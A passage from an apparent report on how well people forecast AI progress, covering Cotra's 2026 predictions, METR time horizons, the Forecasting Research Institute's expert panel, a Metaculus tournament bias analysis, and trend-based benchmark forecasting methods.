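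### The 2026 survey and Cotra's forecasts

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran the survey again in January 2026, with questions that resolve on 31 December 2026. Respondents forecast, among other things, how many months METR's time horizon takes to double. The time horizon is how long a human expert takes to do the software tasks that a model completes about half the time.

Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* lets traders bet on the same question with play money. At one point they gave a 53% chance to a doubling time of less than four months and 11% to more than six. The doubling time from 2019 to 2025 was a little over six months, so the traders thought progress would probably be considerably faster than the long-run trend.

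Cotra, an AI researcher who now works at METR, has published and assessed her own forecasts for both years. She answered the 2025 survey on 13 December 2024, about a week before o3 was announced. She overestimated scores on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath but still finished third, and was one of only two people in the top ten who had forecast before the announcement. Her worst error was on revenue, which she underestimated at about $17 billion. She writes on Planned Obsolescence that her errors were the reverse of the conventional wisdom that people underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate how useful AI will be.

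On 14 January 2026, Cotra published a new set of forecasts. The longest METR time horizon at the time was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. Extending the long-run trend gave a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra thought progress might have sped up recently, so she set her median higher, at 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of around 40.

She abandoned this forecast within two months. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she explains that Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after its predecessor, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. To reach her median, the horizon would have to double only once more in ten months. She now guessed that it would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could still measure it. That would take three doublings, or one every 3.3 months.

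The estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test it. Cotra relied more on the model's results on individual tasks. The model had solved 14 of the 19 tasks that should take a person more than eight hours, at least some of the time. That seems a good reason to think 24 hours was too low, but weak support for any particular higher number.

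In May, METR estimated in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warned that measurements above that level were unreliable with its current tasks, so the official record may never settle the matter. Cotra had foreseen this difficulty, and her 80th percentile allowed for a horizon too long to measure well.

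When a quantity grows exponentially, a modest error in its doubling time can also make a forecast look far off. A horizon of 4.8 hours grows to about 19 hours in a year if it doubles every six months, and to about 38 hours if it doubles every four. A forecaster who assumed six months when the actual doubling time was four would predict half the actual horizon.

Her forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 37 benchmarks into one number, has held up much better. The top score in January was 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, and she extended that trend to 169. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives OpenAI's newest model a score of 167. At the rate Cotra assumed, the remaining two points would take about seven weeks.

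From the same index, she derived a median forecast that the best score on FrontierMath's original three tiers of problems would rise from 40.7% to about 80% by the end of the year. In mid-2026, traders in Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* gave a 99% chance that the best score would reach that level. Her median was therefore probably a little low, though the score can't exceed it by much because it is already near the ceiling.

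A wider review, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), compares many forecasts with what happened over the 18 months to October 2026 and also finds that people expected too little progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts less so. The leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. Todd's own forecasts were also too low. The 2025 survey's accurate medians are consistent with this review only if most of the underestimates concerned 2026 or quantities other than those five benchmarks.

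### Ten tasks for 2026

Cotra also forecast ten tasks that no standard benchmark covers. She thought AI systems had about an 80% chance of managing each of five easier tasks by the end of 2026, and about a 20% chance for each of five harder ones. Planned Obsolescence (2026) gives her verdicts as of 13 August:

| Area | Easier task (about 80%) | Verdict | Harder task (about 20%) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
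| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Met | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not met |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not met |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a short film of festival quality | Not met |
| Designing games | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably met | Make an outstanding original game | Not met |
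| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Met | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, AI systems reached gold level, but none solved the sixth problem, usually the hardest. In July 2026, several systems scored a perfect 42 out of 42. Cotra had considered a perfect score likely six months in advance. The XPT's superforecasters had thought even a gold medal by mid-2025 very unlikely.

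Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May after about 112,000 steps over several months, more than a ten-year-old would need. In June, a newer Claude model called Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours, which Cotra thought was not far from a child's time.

Whether AI systems had written a journal paper depends on what counts as writing one. They had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and formal proof checkers had confirmed them. But several people told Cotra that the systems couldn't explain the results well enough to write the paper on their own. She had been thinking mainly of the mathematics when she made the forecast, and considers the forecast "beaten in spirit".

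Cotra estimates that AI is reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she predicted, mainly because she thinks progress in mathematics is well ahead of her forecasts. She considers both kinds of game task a bit ahead, and logistics and video roughly on schedule. The table alone doesn't show that AI is ahead of her forecasts overall. If her probabilities were right, about five of the ten tasks should be met by the end of December. About 60% of the period had passed by mid-August, so a steady pace would have produced about three. She counts two as clearly met, one as probably met and one as ambiguous.

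The verdicts are also more subjective than benchmark scores. Cotra judged her own forecasts and used two AI models, Fable and Sol, for much of the checking. The models gave different answers on whether an AI could already organise the birthday party. Cotra acknowledges that she chose the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks also tend to be easier for AI systems.

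## The Forecasting Research Institute's recurring expert panel

The earlier contests and surveys mostly collected one set of forecasts each, so they reveal little about how individual forecasters respond to surprises. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the XPT, began asking the same large group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), new questions roughly every month. It plans to continue for at least three years. Open Philanthropy, which had paid for the Hypermind contest, recommended a grant of $1,071,000 over two years, according to its *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel*.

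### Who takes part

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The institute wanted the kind of expert a government might consult, so it invited heavily cited researchers, contributors to large models, economists who study technology and think tank staff. It also recruited 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public, most of whom had put a lot of work into its earlier studies.

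The institute's lists included 4,013 experts, about 7% of whom completed a survey. About 28% of the respondents had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of the people invited, and only 8% worked at a leading AI laboratory, compared with 18% of those invited. The institute corrects for these differences by weighting members' answers, and says the correction barely changes the results. Weighting can't correct for traits that nobody measured, such as a strong opinion about how fast AI is moving.

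Each survey has five or six questions. Experts earn about $167 per survey, superforecasters $83 and members of the public $8, plus prizes for accuracy under proper scoring rules. An expert gets roughly $30 per question, several times what the Hypermind contest offered for its first deadline. The median expert spends 44 minutes on a survey, or about eight minutes per question, and the median superforecaster spends 90 minutes. Eight minutes is short for a benchmark that an economist may never have heard of, but the timer stops when people leave the page to look something up.

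The institute compares the median answers of the experts, the superforecasters and the public. For 68 forecasts in the first three surveys, it was clear whether a higher or a lower answer implied faster progress. The public expected less progress than the experts on 71% of these and more on 21%. Experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, and where they differed, the experts tended to expect more progress. Murphy and colleagues found no systematic difference between the four kinds of expert, so the economists and policy specialists don't seem to be lowering the experts' medians.

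### What a repeated panel can show

When the results of two separate surveys differ, either opinions have changed or different people have replied. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the median date for human-level AI in surveys of researchers moved from 2061 to 2047 in a few years, and leaves open whether the researchers were responding to evidence. A panel surveys the same people repeatedly, so comparing each person's new forecast with their old one can show whether opinions have changed.

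*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a smaller effort of this kind, in which researchers went back to people who had answered an earlier survey. It reports that forecasts of human-level AI had stayed stable. LEAP surveys its members far more often and includes questions with early deadlines, so members can see how accurate they were and adjust. The institute can also check whether the people who were right about 2025 hold different views about 2040. In the XPT, it found no connection between short-term accuracy and long-term forecasts.

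The number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first and second rounds, then by 4% before the third. If the people who left were less interested in AI, the group's median could rise without anyone changing their mind, so a change in the median is evidence of revised views only among people who answered both times.

### LiveCodeBench Pro

LiveCodeBench Pro tests models on difficult programming problems and changes its problem sets over time. In LEAP's fourth survey, open from 20 November to 20 December 2025, members forecast the highest accuracy any model would reach on the benchmark's hard problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives the median expert forecasts as 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problem set for the third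 quarter of 2025.

The question will resolve at 33% or higher, even if models do worse on later problem sets. The experts' median for 2026 will therefore be at least 19 points too low, and the record has already reached their median for 2030. In log-odds, the error is about 60% as large as the Hypermind crowd's error on MATH in 2022. However, a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030.

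However, the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, as a reader noted in a comment below the institute's post. When the panel answered, the top four models had each solved one, a score of 6.7%. The experts' median forecast of 14% therefore amounted to about one more correct answer.

With so few problems, luck matters a lot. A model that could solve 14% of such problems in the long run would still get five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time. If ten such models each tried a separate set, the chance that at least one would get five or more is nearly 40%. GPT-5.2's score is therefore weak evidence of its underlying ability. But the question was about the best score, which a single lucky result can raise, so a forecaster should have allowed for the extra chances that a year of new models and new problem sets would bring.

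The same reader argued that progress was smaller than it looks from the scores. The top four models hadn't all solved the same problem, and between them they had solved three of the 15, or 20%. GPT-5.2 added only two to that total. This is a fair point about what AI systems could do collectively, but it makes the experts' forecast look worse, because a single model with the combined strengths of the existing ones would already have scored 20%, well above the experts' median. Steinhardt had used the same reasoning in 2022 to see that Hypermind's forecast for MMLU was too low.

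### FrontierMath

Respondents to LEAP's first survey, in the summer of 2025, forecast the highest accuracy an AI model would achieve on FrontierMath by three dates. Only the benchmark's original three tiers of problems counted, and Epoch AI's reported scores would normally determine the answer. The record listed in the survey was 19%, set by OpenAI's o4-mini.

| Deadline | Experts' median | Middle half of experts' forecasts | Public's median |
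|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 31% | 27.3% to 37.5% | 27% |
| End of 2027 | 55% | 41.3% to 70% | 38% |
| End of 2030 | 75% | 60% to 90% | 50% |

The superforecasters' forecasts were similar to the experts'. The best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's review of the volunteer survey. The experts' median forecast was almost 10 points too low, and the public's was almost 14 points too low.

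More than three-quarters of the experts gave a central forecast below the result of 40.7%. Each expert also gave a range, and the typical expert saw a 25% chance of a score above 41.3%. The result was therefore just inside the middle half of that expert's distribution, and less of a surprise than the central forecasts suggest. In log-odds, the experts' miss was less than a quarter of Hypermind's on MATH.

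The volunteers who answered AI Digest's survey had forecast more accurately with less information. Their median forecast for the same date was 40%, and they had finished answering by January, months before LEAP began. That median partly reflected the timing of OpenAI's o3 announcement. Still, LEAP's experts could see that a reasoning model had scored 19%, and they were forecasting less than half as far ahead, yet they expected a gain of only 12 points.

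Some members explained their forecasts by pointing to past progress on benchmarks. One recalled that MATH scores had risen from 7% in 2021 to 72% in 2023 and 90% in 2024, and thought FrontierMath could reach 70% to 80% or more by 2028 if models improved on it in a similar way. Another said the FrontierMath record had been rising about five points every couple of months. At that pace, it would have gone from 19% in April to about 40% by the end of the year, which was almost exactly the result, although Murphy and colleagues note that past progress had been slightly slower.

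One pessimist, a mathematician, doubted that language models would ever excel at complex mathematics, arguing that it requires a creativity that doesn't come from patterns in language. Other pessimists thought there was too little good training data, that the fastest progress was over, or that companies had no commercial reason to care about this test. The optimists replied that mathematical answers are easy to check, so developers can easily reward a model for correct answers during training. By the end of 2025, the optimists had proved more accurate about scores, though a high score on problems with checkable answers doesn't refute the mathematician's point about creativity.

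The forecasts for 2027 and 2030 have not resolved yet, but they already look low. By mid-2026, traders on Manifold were almost certain that the record would reach about 80% before the end of the year. If they are right, the record will pass the experts' median forecast for 2030 four years early.

These questions may be harder to settle because Epoch AI has revised the benchmark. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes 295 problems in those tiers, but LEAP's rules refer to the set as it stood in April 2025, so scores on the new version don't automatically count. If Epoch AI changes the problems, the institute is supposed to have somebody test the leading models on the old set, or to settle the question with independent experts.

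### An average of four tests

LEAP's third survey used FrontierMath again in a question about the gap between closed models and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Members forecast the average of the best scores on four tests: the original FrontierMath tiers, a harder fourth tier, SWE-bench Verified and ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. The average for closed models was 30% in September 2025. For the end of that year, the experts' median forecast was 35% and the public's was 31%.

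Both forecasts were very probably too low. FrontierMath rose from LEAP's starting score of 24.8% to 40.7%, which adds 4 points to the average. The best SWE-bench Verified score in the volunteer survey was 80.9%, against LEAP's starting score of 70.8%, which adds another 2.5 points. The average would then be 36.5% even if the other two scores, which both started below 20%, hadn't moved. The official figure may differ somewhat, because LEAP uses the benchmarks' own leaderboards and averages the scores of models that are too close to separate.

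The experts also expected the best open-weight models to average 20%, up from 17.2%, and to remain roughly 15 points behind closed ones through 2030. Some members thought the gap would close simply because both kinds of model would reach the ceiling of the tests. Forecasts of the gap therefore depend partly on when the benchmarks are expected to saturate.

### METR's 80% time horizon

METR's usual measure, the length of task that a model can complete half the time, is a poor guide to whether anyone could rely on the model. METR therefore also reports an 80% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that a model completes 80% of the time. To estimate it, METR times people on software tasks, gives the model the same tasks and fits a curve showing how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses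 80%.

The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon. Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes, while its 50% horizon was at least 16 hours.

The panel forecast this measure in its eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports these medians for the longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026:

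| Group | Median forecast |
|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours |
| Public | 3 hours |

The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. METR published the Mythos figure on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, so a few members may have seen it before they answered. The figure was above the public's median forecast and 18 minutes below the experts', with more than seven months of the year left.

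The forecasts hadn't been unreasonable. The horizon had to double about every seven months to go from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of December, which was close to its pace over the previous six years. METR then published results that more than doubled the record in one day, to 3.1 hours. Even at the old pace, the record would pass the experts' median about a month later.

However, neither the experts' median nor the superforecasters' had turned out too low by 8 May. Both very likely would, but the question doesn't resolve until the end of the year.

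The panel's longer-range forecast is harder to defend. Members estimated when a model would have an 80% horizon of eight hours, a full working day. The median was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Going from 1.5 hours to eight by the middle of 2030 requires one doubling every 21 months, a third of the pace implied by the experts' forecast for 2026. The experts may have expected progress to slow sharply, or the two medians may come from different people. Even at one doubling a year, the horizon would grow from 3.1 hours to eight before the end of 2027.

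On this question, the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts did, whereas in the XPT they had expected less progress than the experts on every AI result that the institute highlighted.

### Is the median expert "substantially underestimating" progress?

The Forecasting Research Institute used this phrase about the median expert after GPT-5.2's result on LiveCodeBench Pro. It added that experts had also underestimated results on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY in the XPT. Five correct answers on one programming test are weak evidence for a claim about AI progress in general. The XPT's experts were also a different group, and the QuALITY result hardly surprised them.

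The longer forecasts are better evidence for the institute's view. The record on LiveCodeBench Pro passed the experts' median forecast for 2030 within weeks, and the record on FrontierMath will probably pass their 2030 median before 2027. Luck on a small problem set can explain the first result but not the second, since FrontierMath has hundreds of problems. The eight-hour forecast seems likely to be overtaken early too. In each case the experts knew roughly what the record was and expected it to rise far more slowly than it had been rising.

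The word "substantially" is less accurate for the near-term forecasts. The FrontierMath result for 2025 was inside the typical expert's middle range, and the experts' time-horizon forecast was still slightly above the record in May. These tests are also not independent, because the same improvements in reasoning models help with mathematics, programming and long software tasks. The panel has so far covered only one period of fast progress, and the same experts would look much better after a year in which scores stalled.

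Critics have objected to the institute's summaries of other questions. One early question described slow, moderate and rapid progress, and asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that each description best matched reality. A member who answers 23% for rapid progress may be predicting that 23% of colleagues will choose it, rather than giving it a 23% chance. Readers raised this in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the blogger titotal explained the error at length, and the institute revised its report.

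The fifth survey asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting ability. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* disputes the description of the superforecasters' answers as "bullish" and says the full report is more nuanced than the institute's blog post. Good Judgment supplied the panel's superforecasters and has a commercial interest in their reputation, but its advice to read the full report is sound. The ordinary benchmark questions are less open to this kind of dispute because outside scores settle them.

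### Did members change their forecasts?

The first question that the institute repeated was about how much AI will have affected society by 2040, rather than about a benchmark. Panel members answered on a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver, in the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.

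Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the average forecast rose:

| Group | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |

The public's forecast barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. The superforecasters' forecast moved about twice as far as the experts', closing roughly half the gap between the two groups. The level that superforecasters most often ranked first changed from "technology of the decade" in 2025 to "technology of the century" by 2026.

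Individual answers were much noisier than the averages. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than a level. If people had only been answering a vague question slightly differently each time, about equal numbers would have moved each way, so the excess of 4 percentage points suggests a small but real upward shift, with a good deal of noise.

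The institute will never score this question, because it considers the answer inherently subjective. The comparison can therefore show that superforecasters changed their views more than experts did, but not whether the change made them more accurate. Repeating the FrontierMath question would be a better test, since members have now seen how far the record rose above their first forecasts. The institute planned to start returning to old questions in the panel's second year, which began in June 2026. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the ninth survey, which was about catastrophes, cybercrime and democratic decline.

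## Pooled records and simple trend rules

Most of the exercises so far covered only a few benchmarks, and it is easier to tell bias from bad luck with more questions. In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts of AI progress from Metaculus, which ran 111 questions as a tournament with prize money. By June 2023, 69 had clear answers, and *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examines whether the forecasts leaned in one direction.

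Forecasting on these 69 questions had closed by April 2021, months before the Hypermind contest opened, and none was about MATH or MMLU. The benchmark questions were mostly about older tests, such as recognising objects in photographs. The other questions were about computing hardware, economic indicators such as share prices, and the number of papers published in branches of AI research.

### Testing for bias

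Prieto took Metaculus's combined forecast at the moment each question closed and found the percentile at which the result landed. If the forecasts were calibrated, about seven of the 69 results should land in each tenth of the percentile range. For tests where a lower number is better, he reversed the percentile so that a high one always meant faster progress than expected.

He then used a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the actual spread of percentiles and a perfectly even one. It found no evidence of bias across the whole tournament. But the different kinds of question had errors in opposite directions, which partly cancelled:

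| Kind of question | Number resolved | Average outcome percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | 32 | 63 |
| Economic indicators | 10 | 37 |
| Computing hardware | 10 | 24 |
| Number of papers | 17 | 23 |
| All questions | 69 | 44 |

An unbiased forecaster would average about 50. The crowd underestimated benchmark progress and overestimated growth in computing and publications. The economic result is consistent with no bias.

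The benchmark result is uncertain. The average of 63 has a 95% confidence interval of about 52 to 74, which only just excludes 50. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation assumes the questions are independent, and many of them were about the same benchmark on two or three dates.

The forecasts were also too narrow. Half of the 32 benchmark results should have landed in the middle half of the forecast, but only 10 did. Of the rest, 15 were above it and 7 were below.

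This happened with COCO, a test of finding objects in photographs. The crowd expected practically no change by June 2021. Its median forecast was 57.36, and the middle half of its forecast ran only from 57.32 to 57.61. A paper with a better result came out about a month after forecasting closed, and the record reached 58.7, an ordinary improvement on the long-run chart.

Expecting no change was sometimes right, though. The record on SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test, was 90.94% in both June 2021 and February 2023, while the crowd had expected 91.85%.

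The forecasters made the opposite mistake on publications, assuming that exponential growth would continue. They expected 9,581 new papers on language processing in the year to January 2022, but there were 8,066. The crowd seems to have trusted trends too much for paper counts and too little for benchmarks, rather than being generally pessimistic or optimistic about AI.

Prieto wasn't convinced by the popular story that AI does surprisingly well on tests while its real-world effects lag behind, though he noted that his findings fit it. Some of the other measures had little to do with AI progress, including the total computing power of the world's top supercomputers, many of which run scientific simulations. The largest forecasting errors on hardware came from a jump in the price of graphics chips, which he later blamed on pandemic shortages and demand from cryptocurrency miners.

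### How accurate were the forecasts?

Metaculus scores a numerical forecast by comparing it with a flat forecast, which treats every value in the allowed range as equally likely. The score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability the forecast gave the actual result divided by the probability the flat forecast gave it. A forecast scores 1 if it gave the result twice as much probability as the flat forecast did.

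The tournament's average score was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all resolved numerical questions on the site. Forecasters typically gave the actual outcome about 1.6 times as much probability as the flat forecast did in the tournament, and 4.5 times as much across the site. About 70% of the tournament's forecasts beat the flat one.

Peter Mühlbacher, who worked for Metaculus, thought these figures made the forecasters look worse than they were. He used the sum of two dice as an example. Somebody who knows the exact probabilities will still do worse than a flat forecast whenever the sum is 2, 3, 4, 10, 11 or 12, and so will beat it on only 67% of rolls. A result of 70% therefore isn't obviously poor.

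He also pointed out that many of the tournament's questions closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual for Metaculus, where forecasters can usually keep updating until much closer to resolution. Prieto agreed that this was an important caveat if the timing difference was as large as Mühlbacher suggested.

Prieto found no relation between a forecast's score and how long before the answer it was made, but his data couldn't rule out a large one. His 95% interval for the effect ran from −0.002 to +0.002 points per day. Over a year, that is up to 0.7 points in either direction, as much as the tournament's average score.

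Other pooled records don't show the same bias. *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions*, published in July 2021, found weak evidence that the site's users had expected too much AI progress. Prieto also looked at a set of Metaculus questions from 2019 and 2020, answered by top forecasters and AI safety experts. They scored 1.766 on the numerical questions and showed no bias, but only 11 of those questions had resolved. Pooling all kinds of AI questions can hide an error that affects only benchmark forecasts, as it did in the tournament.

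### Would the bias last?

Mühlbacher asked Prieto how likely Metaculus was to underestimate benchmark progress again on a similar number of new questions. Prieto was about 80% confident that it had underestimated progress so far, but he gave no number for the future. He wrote that forecasters might have learned from the experience, or AI progress might slow down. He wouldn't bet on a slowdown, but he expected that forecasters had already learned something, and said that he certainly had.

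In August 2023, Metaculus opened a question asking users to forecast the bias in the site's future benchmark forecasts. A value above 0.5 meant that the site would continue to underestimate progress. The discussion ends without giving an outcome.

Even a clear result would have been hard to interpret, because Mühlbacher told users to change their benchmark forecasts if the crowd's answer to the new question was far from 0.5. If they did, they would have removed a bias that the crowd had correctly predicted, and the prediction would then have turned out wrong. The later exercises are more informative. Metaculus's own forecasts for 2023 were slightly off in opposite directions on MATH and MMLU, and the 2025 volunteers' forecasts were too high on one benchmark and too low on others.

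### The misses on one scale

Percentage points are a poor unit for comparing these misses. A model that goes from 50% to 60% has eliminated a fifth of its errors, while one that goes from 89% to 99% has eliminated ten-elevenths of them. Log-odds allow for this by stretching the scale near 0% and 100%:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the score as a fraction. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has about 2.2, and 99% has about 4.6. Scores below 50% have negative log-odds, for example about −2.2 for 10%.

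To measure a miss, subtract the log-odds of the median forecast from the log-odds of the result. For MATH in 2022, the forecast was 12.7% and the result was 50.3%:

ln(0.503 / 0.497) − ln(0.127 / 0.873) = 0.01 − (−1.93) = +1.94

A positive number means that the forecast was too low.

| Forecasters | Months ahead | Benchmark | Median | Result | Miss in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, 2021 | 9 | MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +1.94 |
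| | | MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +0.44 |
| | | Something Something v2 (video) | 73.0% | 75.3% | +0.12 |
| | | CIFAR-10 (robustness) | 70.4% | 66.6% | −0.18 |
| Hypermind, 2022 | about 11 | MATH | 64.1% | 69.6% | +0.25 |
| | | MMLU | 72.5% | 86.4% | +0.88 |
| Volunteer survey for 2025 | 11 to 13 | Cybench | 62% | 82% | +1.03 |
| | | OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% | +0.57 |
| | | FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | +0.03 |
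| | | SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | −0.55 |
| LEAP experts, 2025 | under 6 | FrontierMath | 31% | 40.7% | +0.42 |

RE-Bench is missing because its scores can exceed 1, so they have no log-odds.

The first MATH forecast missed by almost twice as much as any other, which strongly affects any comparison between years. The average size of Hypermind's four misses for 2022 was 0.67, compared with 0.55 for the volunteers' four in 2025. Without MATH, Hypermind's average was 0.25, and its 2021 crowd looks better than the volunteers.

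That comparison is unfair to the volunteers, because their benchmarks moved much further. A fairer measure is the share of the actual rise, in log-odds, that forecasters expected. Hypermind's crowd expected about a quarter of the rise on MATH and two-fifths of the rise on MMLU. The volunteers expected about half of the rise on Cybench, three-quarters on OSWorld and nearly all of it on FrontierMath, although most of them knew about o3 by then. On SWE-bench Verified, they expected nearly one and a half times the actual rise. By this measure, forecasters had improved a good deal since 2021.

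The misses in the 2021 Metaculus tournament were small by comparison. Among its benchmarks scored as percentages, the largest underestimate was on PASCAL-Context, which tests labelling every part of an image. The crowd's median forecast, made almost two years ahead, was 63.56% for February 2023. The result was 68.87%, a miss of 0.24 in log-odds. So Prieto's evidence suggests that forecasters were slightly pessimistic about established benchmarks, but a bias that small can't explain a miss like the one on MATH.

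The table does not show how uncertain the forecasters were. Hypermind's forecast of MMLU in 2022 missed by less than the volunteers' forecasts of SWE-bench Verified, but it was the worse forecast because the result fell outside the crowd's 90% interval. For SWE-bench Verified, 87% of the volunteers' 80% intervals contained the result.

Pooling also mixes forecasts with different lead times. LEAP's experts forecast FrontierMath less than half a year ahead and missed by 0.42, which is worse than missing by the same amount a year ahead.

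The log-odds scale is slightly wrong for multiple-choice tests because it treats 0% as the bottom, but guessing earns 25% on MMLU. Counting only the part of the score above guessing increases the 2022 MMLU miss from 0.44 to 0.56. This doesn't change the order of the larger misses, but it is a reason not to give much weight to small differences between rows.

### What a trend could predict for MATH

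On the XPT's 38 resolved questions, the median forecasts didn't clearly beat a rule that extended the current trend. In August 2021, MATH had hardly any trend to extend, because the record had not changed since the first scores that March, and scores from a single date don't determine a slope.

The only trend available was the one across model sizes, which took no account of better methods.

A forecaster could instead have borrowed a rate of progress from other benchmarks, but the forecast would depend heavily on which ones. Progress on mature tests was slow. The COCO record rose from 58.7 to 65.4 in the 20 months to February 2023, a gain of about 0.17 in log-odds per year, and the SQuAD 2.0 record didn't change. If MATH's 6.9% had risen by 0.2 in log-odds over a year, it would have reached about 8%.

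The early jump on LAMBADA, the language test that Owain Evans mentioned, leads to a very different result. It was a gain of 2.5 in log-odds within a year, and the same gain on MATH would have raised the record to about 47%, close to Minerva's score.

The crowd's forecast of 12.7% was between these two answers, and much closer to the slow one. Evans chose LAMBADA with hindsight, and a forecaster in 2021 could reasonably have doubted that it applied.

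Even so, a modest allowance for such a jump would have put Minerva's score inside the 90% interval. If a forecaster had given a LAMBADA-like jump a one-in-five chance, with scores centred on 47% if it happened, and had put the remaining probability on scores below 20%, the median would still have been close to the crowd's. Minerva's score would have been at about the 90th percentile.

OSWorld did have a trend by late 2024, as its scores had risen from 12% to 24.5%. Extending that rise as a straight line in log-odds to the end of 2025 gives about 60%. This matches the volunteers' median forecast, so the simple extrapolation would have been as accurate as the crowd.

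### Predicting scores from computing power

David Owen's 2024 study was one of the earlier attempts to turn this kind of extrapolation into a tested method. It related benchmark scores to training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, and found that each tenfold increase in compute improved performance by about the same amount. Developers often train small models for longer than is efficient, because small models are cheaper to run, and Owen adjusted for this.

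*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) describes earlier findings that average scores over many tasks were predictable from compute, while scores on individual tasks were noisy. It also cites a claim that nobody can reliably predict progress on a task until some model does better than guessing. That would make it difficult to forecast scores on the hardest new benchmarks, where they start close to zero.

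Different companies also get different results from the same compute. To account for this, Ruan (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, estimated the general ability of about 100 public models from their scores on several benchmarks. Scores on a given test followed a smooth S-shaped curve when plotted against general ability, even for some skills that had seemed to appear suddenly in large models.

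An S-shaped curve of this kind is a straight line in log-odds. If a benchmark score starts at 20% and gains 1.5 in log-odds every year, it reaches 53% after one year, 83% after two and 96% after three. The score rises quickly at first and then slows, even though the log-odds rise at a constant rate.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six such methods. Some predicted a score directly from a model's release date or training compute. Others first used the date or compute to predict a measure of general ability, then predicted the score from that measure. The measure was either a summary of the model's results on other benchmarks or its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers.

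To test the methods, the researchers sorted 38 models by release date, fitted each method to the older ones and predicted the newer ones. These are the typical errors for the best models of their time, in percentage points:

| Starting from | Direct prediction | Through Chatbot Arena rating | Through summary of other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

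Release date was a better predictor than compute in both two-step methods. It reflects improvements in algorithms as well as growth in compute, though it does not itself affect a model's ability. Release dates are also public, whereas companies have mostly stopped disclosing how much compute they use. The test included few record-setting models, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

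Pimpale and colleagues chose the method based on release date and Chatbot Arena ratings, because the data were available for nearly every leading model. They published forecasts for January 2026 in February 2025, a few weeks after the volunteer survey closed:

| Benchmark | Formula | Volunteers' median | Result at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
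| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

On the two benchmarks scored as percentages, the formula made almost the same errors as the volunteers. Its forecasts were too high on SWE-bench Verified and far too low on Cybench. The volunteers' errors are therefore hard to blame on psychology, since extending a straight line produced nearly the same ones. The similarity also suggests that the volunteers' judgment added little information beyond the trend.

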